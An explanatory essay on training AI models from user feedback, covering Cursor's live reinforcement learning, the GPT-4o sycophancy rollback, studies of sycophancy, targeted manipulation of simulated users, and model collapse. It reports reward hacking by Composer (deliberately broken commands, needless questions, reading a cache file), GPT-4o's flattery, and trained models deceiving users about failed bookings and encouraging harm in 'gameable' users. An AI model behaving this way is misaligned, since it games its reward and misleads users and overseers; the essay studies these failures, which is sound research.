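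Live training is also much less efficient than simulation. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied computing infrastructure for Composer, calls it the "cherry on top" of the simulated stage. He explains in the podcast that a simulator can run 16 or even 128 attempts at the same task, while a user's request gets only one. If the user is unhappy, Composer may have done badly or the request may have been unusually hard, so each update needs a large number of sessions to average out differences in difficulty. Expensive processors also sit idle while Cursor waits for new data, and users get the bad results when an experiment goes wrong.

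### What the A/B test measured

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5, the model before Composer 2, by giving each to different users in an A/B test. Jackson and colleagues report only percentage changes. The table adds invented starting values to show what the changes would mean if they are relative.

| Measure | Reported change | Invented old value | Resulting new value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% | 80% | 81.8% |
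| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% | 10% | 9.7% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% | 20 seconds | 17.9 seconds |

With these starting values, about 3 fewer users in every 1,000 would send a complaint. Reliably detecting a change that small takes roughly 140,000 interactions with each version. Cursor is large enough to collect that many easily, so the improvements may well be real, but it reports no sample sizes or margins of error.

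Cursor also doesn't explain how it recognises a dissatisfied message, how long an edit has to last to count as kept, or how many rounds of live training separated the versions. It didn't compare live training with an equal amount of extra training in simulation. It doesn't say which users' sessions enter the training data or what those users agreed to. Code can contain trade secrets and passwords, so this matters at least as much as it does for chat.

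The first measure can also improve when Composer avoids difficult edits, as it at one point learned to do. Suppose users make 100 requests, half of them easy and half hard, and keep 95% of the easy edits and 70% of the hard ones. If Composer edits code for every request, users keep 82.5% of its edits. If it avoids half of the hard requests, it makes only 75 edits and users keep 65 of them, or 86.7%. That is a relative rise of 5%, more than twice the reported rise, although users end up with fewer useful edits.

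### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

The first case of reward hacking came from how Cursor filtered its training data. Composer uses tools by writing commands in a fixed format, which it sometimes gets wrong, and Cursor originally discarded examples with these errors. Composer learned to write broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward.

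Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of solving a task. A serious attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while a broken command brings no reward or penalty. Training made failed attempts less likely, so anything that avoided the penalty, including broken commands, became relatively more likely even without a direct reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken commands and treating them as bad examples. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered the problem.

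Tab can also avoid a negative reward by showing nothing, which earns 0, but this is intentional. A programmer who gets no suggestion from Tab can keep typing, while someone who asked Composer to fix a bug still has the bug if Composer doesn't attempt the fix.

In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor does want it to ask when a request is ambiguous, and programmers often write short, vague requests. But the reward never penalized asking too much, so Composer edited code less and less often. Cursor noticed this while monitoring the model and changed the reward until the editing rate was stable.

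Jackson and colleagues don't describe the new reward. Penalizing every question equally would have caused the opposite problem, with Composer guessing what users meant even when asking would save them time. A better reward for a question would depend on what happens after the user answers it.

### Whether real users make cheating harder

Cursor argues that live training creates more opportunities for reward hacking but makes it harder to sustain. In simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get work done, so they notice when a model isn't helping. Developers can then use each attempt at cheating as a bug report to improve the reward.

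The argument is sound for failures that users notice and that lower the reward. For example, a user has an obvious reason to complain when a request ends in a broken command. Live sessions also have no artificial environment for the model to detect and exploit.

But the argument depends on a condition that Jackson and colleagues state themselves: "If our reward truly captures what users want". Both cases of reward hacking happened because the reward didn't. Needless questions presumably annoyed people, yet their reactions didn't lower the reward enough to stop the model from asking them. Cursor's staff had to look beyond the reward, notice the falling editing rate and step in. Looking beyond the reward can also expose cheating in simulation, which is easier to detect than the argument suggests. Cursor used automated monitoring tools to catch Composer 2.5 reading the leftover cache file.

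User reactions are least useful when the harm is hidden. Suppose the online shop's programmer asks Composer to stop the checkout page from crashing when a payment takes too long. A careful fix would check whether the payment went through, while a quick one would hide the error, which stops the crash but leaves some paid orders unrecorded. If programmers keep 85% of the quick fixes and 80% of the careful ones, perhaps because the careful ones change more code, training will favour the quick fix.

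Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but the shop might not discover its missing orders until a month later. Cursor could have released 144 versions by then, at one every five hours. The programmer might then delete the faulty code, but the deletion would affect training only if Cursor linked it to the original session and still used data that old. Training on month-old data would conflict with Cursor's preference for on-policy data.

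Other harms fall on people who never use Cursor. If Composer leaves a security flaw in a shop's checkout page, thieves may steal customers' card numbers, but the reward is based only on the programmer's reactions. Users can also approve of behaviour that is bad for them, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o in 2025.

Simulated tasks can cover some of these gaps. A developer can write a task with hidden tests for lost payments or security flaws and penalise a model that fails them, even if its code would have satisfied a user. Live sessions include vague requests and impatient people, which are difficult to simulate. Because the two sources cover different problems, developers have a reason to keep using simulated tasks after live training begins, both to train the model further and to check each new version.

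Jackson and colleagues expect tasks to get longer, with agents working in the background for hours before a user judges the result. Users will react less often, but they will be reacting to finished work, which may reveal problems that a single edit would not. Cassano expects this to lengthen the training cycle. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. One difficulty is that the method needs large batches to make progress, and a single company would produce far fewer sessions than Cursor's whole user base.

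### After the sale to SpaceX

Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX completed its purchase of the company on 14 August 2026. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 30 November that the editor is now called Grok Build but keeps the software through which its agents work.

It is unclear whether the live training still runs. Composer 2.5 was in use on 5 November, when outages.live's *Cursor* (2026) recorded a fault in it. Cursor's announcements of Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.5 describe reinforcement learning on constructed tasks but don't mention the five-hour cycle. Grok 4.5 did learn from user data in another way, since its training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, some of which recorded how developers worked with AI agents. Model developers can reuse such records for any model, but most of these sessions used other models, so the data is not on-policy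 for Grok.

Meta's experiments with public conversations and heart emojis each covered a single round of training, while Cursor repeated the whole cycle several times a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain called their approach to Tab unusual because most developers trained on fixed data or paid people for labels, and released new models only every few months.

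## The 2025 GPT-4o update and training on users' approval

Like Cursor, OpenAI has trained models on its users' reactions. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT assistant, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it pleased or agreed with users at the expense of the truth or their own interests. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

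OpenAI explained the failure in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then in a more technical one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

### What changed and what the tests showed

GPT-4o's reinforcement learning uses several rewards, for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. It also changed how the model uses memory and added newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

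An added reward can change which answer scores highest even if the other rewards stay the same. Suppose someone plans to put all their savings into a weak business idea. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on expected user ratings, while an enthusiastic reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the totals are

candid reply: 0.8 − 0.3w

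enthusiastic reply: 0.6 + 0.3w

The enthusiastic reply wins once w exceeds one third. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its real weights.

Before the release, OpenAI checked the new model in several ways.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of questions | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like the model |
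| Conversations with expert testers | General impression of its behaviour | Some felt it was slightly off |
| Dedicated test for sycophancy | – | None in the release process |

The A/B test was a weak check on this change because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which the training had taught the model to get. A user who enjoys flattery will give it a thumbs-up in the test just as in training. Some expert testers had noticed a change in tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy.

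OpenAI released the model because its measurements were good, despite a few people's unease, and later called this "the wrong call". The release began on 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

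### What OpenAI knows about the cause

OpenAI knows firsthand that it added the reward, had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead despite some testers' doubts, but it is inferring why the model changed. In the second post, OpenAI gives an "early assessment" that the changes may together have caused the problem. It believes that they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the shift larger. It also saw that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

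OpenAI does not report the obvious experiment, which is to repeat the training without the ratings reward and compare the two models. It also gives no figures for how often the model was sycophantic before and after the update. In its first post, OpenAI was more definite, saying that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". That post also describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of training, so it is unclear how much the new reward differed from what OpenAI already did.

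OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. Most of these measures help to detect a bad model. OpenAI also promised to change the training itself by giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This is harder to measure than a thumbs-up, because users may not regret a decision until months later.

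### Why training can strengthen agreement

Sycophancy can be a form of reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classes it with wordiness and excessive politeness as a surface feature that raises reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training makes sycophancy more common.

Consider a prompt x in which a user states a false belief. Before reinforcement learning, the starting model agrees with the user with probability p and corrects them otherwise. Ideal training gives each possible reply y a new probability:

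π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · e^(β · r(x, y)) / Z

π_base is the starting model, r is the reward, and Z rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. A larger β means stronger training. This β is the inverse of the one in direct preference optimization, where a larger value keeps the model closer to its starting point.

Let A be 1 if a reply agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The change in the probability of agreement is

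Cov(A, e^(β · r)) / Z = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

The covariance, taken over the starting model's replies, is positive when agreement and high reward tend to occur together. On the right, m₁ is the average of e^(β · r) among agreeing replies and m₀ is the average among correcting ones. Training therefore increases agreement exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If training is weak, comparing the average rewards of the two groups is usually enough.

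Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time. The table shows what happens when agreeing earns one point more reward than correcting the belief, and when correcting it earns one point more than agreeing.

| β | Agreement if agreeing earns 1 and correcting earns 0 | Agreement if agreeing earns 0 and correcting earns 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 8% |
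| 2 | 65% | 3% |
| 3 | 83% | 1% |

Stronger training makes the model more or less sycophantic, depending on the reward. The effect also depends on the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model agrees with the false belief. If the starting model almost never agrees, training has very little agreement to strengthen.

Average rewards can be misleading about which replies strong training will make more common. Suppose every correction earns a reward of 1, while agreeing replies earn 0 nine times out of ten and 4 otherwise. Agreement has the lower average reward, 0.4, and weak training with β = 0.1 reduces the share of agreeing replies from 20% to 19%. But strong training with β = 1 raises it to 37%, despite the lower average, because the exponential gives so much weight to the few replies that earn 4.

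Shapira and colleagues show that a reward model that can exactly fit people's choices between replies will, on average, score agreeing replies above corrections when the average log-odds of people choosing the agreeing reply are positive. They conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because people may favour answers that match their own mistakes. They don't test the conjecture, but ChatGPT's thumbs ratings do come from the users who wrote the prompts.

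The researchers tested whether existing reward models favour replies that agree with the user. They took quiz questions and added pressure from the user, such as a tentative wrong answer or a challenge to the model's correct one. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The average reward was higher for the agreeing replies on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When the researchers generated more replies and kept only the one with the highest reward, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the rest, as the theory predicts.

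Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false belief:

λ = max(0, (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀))

In the left-hand column of the example, a λ of 1 cancels the advantage of agreement, so the model keeps agreeing 20% of the time. Of all models that agree no more often than the starting model, this one is closest to the result of ordinary training, so the penalty should preserve most of what training teaches.

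The penalty stops training from adding sycophancy but doesn't remove what the model already had. It also requires a program that recognises false beliefs and detects when a reply agrees with them, even if the agreement is only implied. Training may exploit that program's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues have not tried their penalty in a full training run. The penalty also wouldn't cover everything GPT-4o did, since a model can fuel someone's anger without endorsing a false claim.

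### Simulated users who rewarded harmful replies

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on approval could lead models to manipulate and deceive users. They trained small models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users in four settings.

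| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as drinking or stealing | To encourage the user |
| Booking flights, hotels or events | No mention that the booking tool had failed | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something risky | The user took the risk and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers |
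| Political questions | Agreement with the user's views | To agree even with extreme views |

Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated this with new conversations. Llama had safety training and mostly behaved well at first, but it learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds. Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters did the same.

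In the therapy setting, the researchers then made most users sensible and a few "gameable", meaning that those few gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A short calculation shows why targeting pays. Suppose a harmful reply raises the rating by a with a gameable user and lowers it by b with anyone else. If a share q of users is gameable and the model can't tell who they are, harmful replies pay only when

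q · a > (1 − q) · b

With q = 0.02, a would have to be more than 49 times b. A model that can recognise gameable users doesn't face this trade-off, so training rewards it for harming them however few they are. *On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs*, a forum summary of the study, suggests that the number of examples from gameable users matters more than their share. A service with hundreds of millions of users could supply many such examples.

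The model received notes about each user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It could also learn to use an arbitrary cue. In a version with equal numbers of gameable and other users, it learned to target people whose notes suggested they liked red and to treat those who liked blue properly. When the notes and opening messages gave no clue, the model had to judge from the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

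The researchers tried two remedies:

- **Adding safety data:** they mixed in examples of good and bad behaviour from existing safety datasets. This had little effect on the harm, even when such examples made up as much as 75% of the training data.
- **Filtering:** they had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk people out of booking, which is harder to detect.

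The filter sometimes missed subtle manipulation. In the therapy and political settings, it removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline ones. If slightly worse replies consistently get better ratings, a model can learn this pattern and produce replies worse than any in its training data.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often didn't reveal the harm either. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Adding safety data improved the scores without fixing the behaviour in the therapy setting. OpenAI's promised sycophancy tests might therefore detect a model that flatters everyone but miss one that flatters only certain people.

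All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harm. The booking tool always failed, and taking a risk usually turned out well for the user, at least at first. The results show what training can do with such ratings, but they don't measure how many real people would give them. User ratings were the only reward that taught the model its task, whereas OpenAI combined user ratings with several other rewards. OpenAI also reported no sign that GPT-4o had targeted particular users.

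### Ratings, AI judges and user profiles

In a later study at Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets in which people had chosen between chatbot answers. To separate warranted agreement from sycophancy, they used a language model to judge how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether agreement was appropriate. The table compares the preferred answers with the rejected ones.

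| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid workers playing users) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

People favoured agreeable answers only slightly, and often most strongly when the user was right. This is evidence against the idea that human ratings teach models to flatter because people generally prefer flattery. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, because its visitors judge answers to their own questions. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, its voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less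 agreeable one. The two datasets differ in their users, questions and instructions, so the reason for the contrast is unclear.

Even a weak preference can matter, since strong training magnifies small differences in reward. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these collections, so their work doesn't show how much sycophancy training on the ratings would produce.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback from AI models following explicit rules could avoid people's biases. The Meta study found that such feedback can also be biased. Its researchers asked Claude Opus to write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some of the resulting rules rewarded agreement, and the one for social harmony favoured replies that avoid correcting users even when the users are wrong.

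They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with each set of rules and another with rules for the opposite value. Models trained to show the value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test conversations, compared with 36.9% for those trained on its opposite. All 20 values increased inappropriate agreement relative to their opposites, but the researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. When they tested 20 randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

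Information about the user had a larger effect. The researchers gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user, followed by a message written to suit that person and invite agreement. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The user's profile had a smaller effect when a long conversation separated it from the message.

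This gives some support to OpenAI's suspicion about memory, although the profiles were synthetic and more explicit than a real assistant's notes might be. It also means that a model can become more sycophantic after release without retraining, as it receives more information about its users.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' automatic judge matched the majority view of three of the study's authors on 92% of 299 replies. But those three were not the users receiving the replies, which is a common gap in this research. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, reviewed five ways of measuring sycophancy, such as asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer or giving the model a description of the user. They found that none of the studies measured how people perceive sycophantic replies, and they recommend a narrower term, such as "agreeableness bias",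 when researchers haven't asked people.

A researcher can tell that a model has endorsed a factual error without asking the user, so the criticism matters more for emotional support, where the same sentence may comfort one person and strike another as false. Asking people once may not be enough, since the users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the sycophantic model. A better study would ask people again after they had acted on the model's advice.

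### Testing on real conversations before release

In 2026 OpenAI introduced a way to test models on real conversations without relying on users' approval. The company takes recorded conversations, removes the assistant's last reply and has the new model write another. A judging model then looks for bad behaviour in the new replies. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI says it now uses this method alongside its other pre-release checks.

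*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports tests on four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers made their predictions before seeing how the model behaved in use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the method correctly predicted in 92% of cases whether a problem would become more or less common. The models also showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely in the simulations as in real use.

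Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested the method on public conversations from WildChat. Five OpenAI models wrote new final replies to about 100,000 conversations, and a judging model checked the replies for 19 kinds of bad behaviour. The paper compared the rates of bad behaviour with those in at least about 200,000 private conversations per model.

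For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the predicted rates were wrong by a factor of about three on average. If the method predicts a problem in 1 of every 1,000 replies, an error of that size would mean the true rate is about 1 in 3,000 or 3 in 1,000. Across all five models, 95% of predictions were within a factor of 11. That is precise enough to separate common problems from very rare ones, but often not precise enough to tell whether a new model is somewhat worse than the last.

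Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the five models on each problem. The rankings from WildChat and from private conversations had an average correlation of 0.57, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Prediction errors were about 37 times as large for six problems, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished work, as for the other problems. These six mostly arise when a model uses tools or carries out long tasks, and their errors were larger because WildChat contains few conversations of this kind.

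This method avoids the main weakness of the GPT-4o A/B test because a judge examines each reply and users' ratings aren't used. But the judge can miss a problem it isn't told to look for, and none of the 19 categories is sycophancy. The closest is emotional reliance on the assistant. In another test, Sheahan and Carroll gave GPT-5.4 no list and asked it to flag anything it considered misaligned in replies from 15 models by four companies. They report how the models ranked overall, but not how much sycophancy the judge found.

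About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations contain no more than two user messages, so they offer little chance to see a model grow more flattering over a long exchange. The users were also talking to an older model, so the test can't show how people would behave after weeks with the new one.

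## Models retrained on data that they have influenced

Once a new model is in use, its users adapt to it and its output spreads across the web, so the training data for its successor partly reflects the model. Research on model collapse covers the effects of training models on earlier models' output, and research on performative prediction covers the effects of retraining a model on people's reactions to it.

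### Models trained on their predecessors' text

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made model collapse widely known. It describes an early stage, in which models forget rare cases, and a late stage, in which their output varies little and barely resembles the original data.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Given each 64-token passage, the model then generated the next 64 tokens, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. The researchers fine-tuned the next model on this dataset instead of the articles, then used that model to generate the training data for the one after it.

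Perplexity on real text rose from about 20 to 28 over the generations, meaning the models' predictions got worse. In one example, the first model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a muddled passage about architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. This version used ten passes through the data instead of five, so the real data may not explain the whole difference. The models also generated text using a method that favoured highly probable continuations, which reduces variety even without retraining.

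### The simplest case

The same process can happen when someone fits a bell curve to 100 real numbers, draws 100 new numbers from the curve, fits another curve to those, and repeats. Any 100 numbers lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true average of the distribution they came from, so the fitted variance is on average 99/100 of that distribution's variance. After t rounds, the expected variance is 0.99^t of the original.

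If a tenth of each round's numbers are fresh real ones, and V is the current variance as a fraction of the original, the next round's expected variance is

0.99 · (0.9V + 0.1)

| Rounds | Expected variance, no real data | Expected variance, a tenth real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 90% | 94% |
| 50 | 61% | 91% |
| 100 | 37% | 91% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 91% |

The right-hand column leaves out random drift in the curve's average. Including it raises the final figure to about 95%, because the real and synthetic numbers then have slightly different averages, which makes the mixture more spread out.

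Rare cases can disappear much sooner. If 1% of the shop's complaints are about a recalled charger, a sample of 100 complaints has a 37% chance of containing none. A model that copies the frequencies in its sample would then never produce such a complaint again.

In their proof, Shumailov and colleagues divide by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance, so it does not shrink on average. But a proof in *Context Collapse* (2026) implies that the variance still goes to zero in almost every run, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average at 100% of its original value. A typical run would have about 36% of its original variance after 100 rounds. If the sample grows fast enough, for example by doubling each round, the variance no longer goes to zero.

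### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers usually add new data to their collections instead of throwing the old data away. They compared the two practices in linear regression, where each model generates answers for the next one to learn from. The expected error of the nth model is

replacement: σ²d/(T − d − 1) · n

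accumulation: σ²d/(T − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the answers, d is the number of features and T is the number of examples added each time. The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. For the nth model, the latest batch is 1/n of the data, so its noise adds only 1/n² as much to the squared error.

The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's. In the middle column, developers discard the old data but generate larger and larger synthetic datasets to match the size of the accumulated ones.

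| Models trained so far | Replacement | Replacement with growing datasets | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained sequences of language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. The loss on held-out stories rose when each model trained only on the previous model's stories, but stayed level or fell when new stories were added to the existing data. Generating more stories per generation slowed this rise but didn't stop it. The original "real" stories were also synthetic, written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

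A model that generates the shapes of drug molecules gave similar results. Accumulating data only slowed the damage to a model that generates faces. Its faces still differed in major ways, such as gender, but lost details like glasses.

### A bounded error can still be a problem

Accumulation stops the error from growing indefinitely, but the final model can still be worse than one trained on real data alone, as *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, use this stricter comparison. They analyse a single round of linear regression on mixed data and find that, with many examples per feature, the error is about

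σ²d/n + s²c²

In this formula, n is the total number of examples, s is the synthetic share, and c² is the average squared difference between synthetic and real answers. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, which has the same form as the lasting error that Li and Zou found for joint training.

Dohmatob and colleagues stress that even 1% synthetic data can cause this kind of collapse. That is true under their definition, but the effect may be small. With s = 0.01, the lasting error is one ten-thousandth of c². If σ² and c² are both 1 and there are 100 features, the lasting error equals the ordinary error only at a million examples, compared with 10,000 when s = 0.1.

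They also trained small GPT-2 models on mixtures of stories. Moderate amounts of good synthetic text slowed the improvement from more data. They expect the improvement to stop eventually, but this is a prediction from the theory.

In their analysis, giving synthetic examples less weight doesn't solve the problem, because the best weight approaches zero as real data becomes plentiful. The same happened in the shop's calculation.

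Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw it as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

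The definitions can also hide what went wrong. In the theorem by Shumailov and colleagues, the variance shrinks while the average distance from the original data grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the mean of the fitted curve drifts, not because the variance shrinks.

### Fresh real data

The web also gains new human writing, which Gerstgrasser and colleagues left out. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) adds new real data to the bell-curve model. Each round adds a batch in which a share s is drawn from the latest fitted curve and the rest is real. All the data accumulates, and nobody knows which examples are synthetic.

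They prove that the fitted curve approaches the true one whenever the ratio of each round's new real data to all data collected so far sums to infinity over the rounds. Any fixed fraction of real data in each batch is enough, and the fraction can even fall towards zero if it falls slowly. With equal batches, a fraction of 1/log t in round t is enough, but 1/√t is not.

How fast the error in the average falls depends heavily on s, the synthetic share. When s is below one half, the error falls at the same rate as with real data alone, so halving it takes about twice as much data. At s = 0.9, halving it takes 32 times as much data, and at s = 0.99 about 10^15 times. When s is large, the error can also rise at first. In one case with 20 initial real examples and s = 0.9, it rose by 25% before falling.

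The web is probably still on the favourable side of this threshold, since Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of pages contain machine-written text. But s refers to newly collected data, and the share among new pages is probably higher because the overall share is rising.

Turgeman and Tirer's result is compatible with the lasting error in *Strong Model Collapse* because the two studies make different assumptions about the synthetic data. *Strong Model Collapse* keeps its quality fixed, as if a developer kept using the same flawed simulator. In Turgeman and Tirer's bell-curve setting, each newly fitted model generates the next batch, so the synthetic data improves along with the model. The real data also follows a bell curve exactly, so the model has no systematic error that more data can't correct.

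Language models do have such errors. In Turgeman and Tirer's test with an image generator, every mixture that included real data produced a better model than the first, but the improvement eventually stopped when the share of synthetic data was large.

The outcome therefore depends on whether developers keep old data, whether new real data keeps arriving, and whether the synthetic data gets closer to the real data. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that leading developers' practices make catastrophic collapse unlikely, though they take the loss of rare cases seriously. A company that trains a small model only on last month's machine-written answers would be much closer to the conditions in which Shumailov and colleagues saw collapse.

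### Filtering with a verifier

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes, and often use a verifier, which may be a person, a program or another model, to reject bad examples. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) shows why this can work even when most of the model's answers are wrong. It reports on a small model trained to calculate eigenvalues, which describe how a matrix stretches space. The model's first answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of problems. Among 50 candidate answers, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of problems. But the model could not reliably pick out the good candidates, and when it chose the one to which it assigned the highest probability, its accuracy was 19.2%.

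A verifier doesn't have to be perfect either. For problems with two possible answers, suppose the generating model is wrong with probability p, and the verifier keeps correct answers with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. With unlimited data, training succeeds if

p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

This means the verifier must keep more correct answers than wrong ones. Without a filter, the limit is p = 0.5. A verifier that keeps 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones raises the limit to 0.8.

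A stronger model isn't always a better verifier. When Feng and colleagues filtered news summaries written by Llama-2, using Llama-2 itself to select them gave better results than using the newer Llama-3.

Over many rounds, the verifier's own mistakes become more important. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove for linear regression that repeated filtering and retraining pulls a model towards what the verifier believes, provided the amount of verified data keeps growing. Suppose the true average is 10 messages per complaint, the shop's first estimate is 14 and the verifier believes it is 9. If each round halves the distance to the verifier's belief, the estimates are

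14 → 11.5 → 10.25 → 9.63 → 9.31 → … → 9

The error falls from 4 to 0.25 in two rounds and then climbs towards 1. A developer who checked only the first two rounds would conclude that the method worked.

Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own images, each time keeping the 10% that the verifier rated best. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, the generator reached 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. The verifier had been trained on those 60,000 images, so it passed on information from real data that the generator had not been trained on. With weaker verifiers, image quality plateaued early or declined.

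In a test on news summaries, the verifier compared each summary with one written by a person. Training on filtered summaries improved the model for several rounds before levelling off. Without a filter, the model stayed near its starting score for 15 rounds, so retraining on its own output neither helped nor caused a collapse.

When a company trains a model on users' reactions, the users act as verifiers. Cursor's preference for fresh data resembles replacement because old sessions quickly lose their value, but each new session also brings information from outside the model. The danger is that the model could move towards what users approve of, including their mistakes, as it did in Kongsilp's simulations when a judge counted polite thanks as success.

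### When people change in response to a model

The theory of model collapse usually assumes that the real data stays the same. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the case where the model changes the data, as when a bank's forecasts help cause defaults.

Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that appears while that model is in use. Repeated retraining fits each new model to the data produced under the previous one. A model θ* is a stable point if retraining on its own data returns the same model:

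θ* = the θ that minimises the average of loss(z; θ) over data z from D(θ*)

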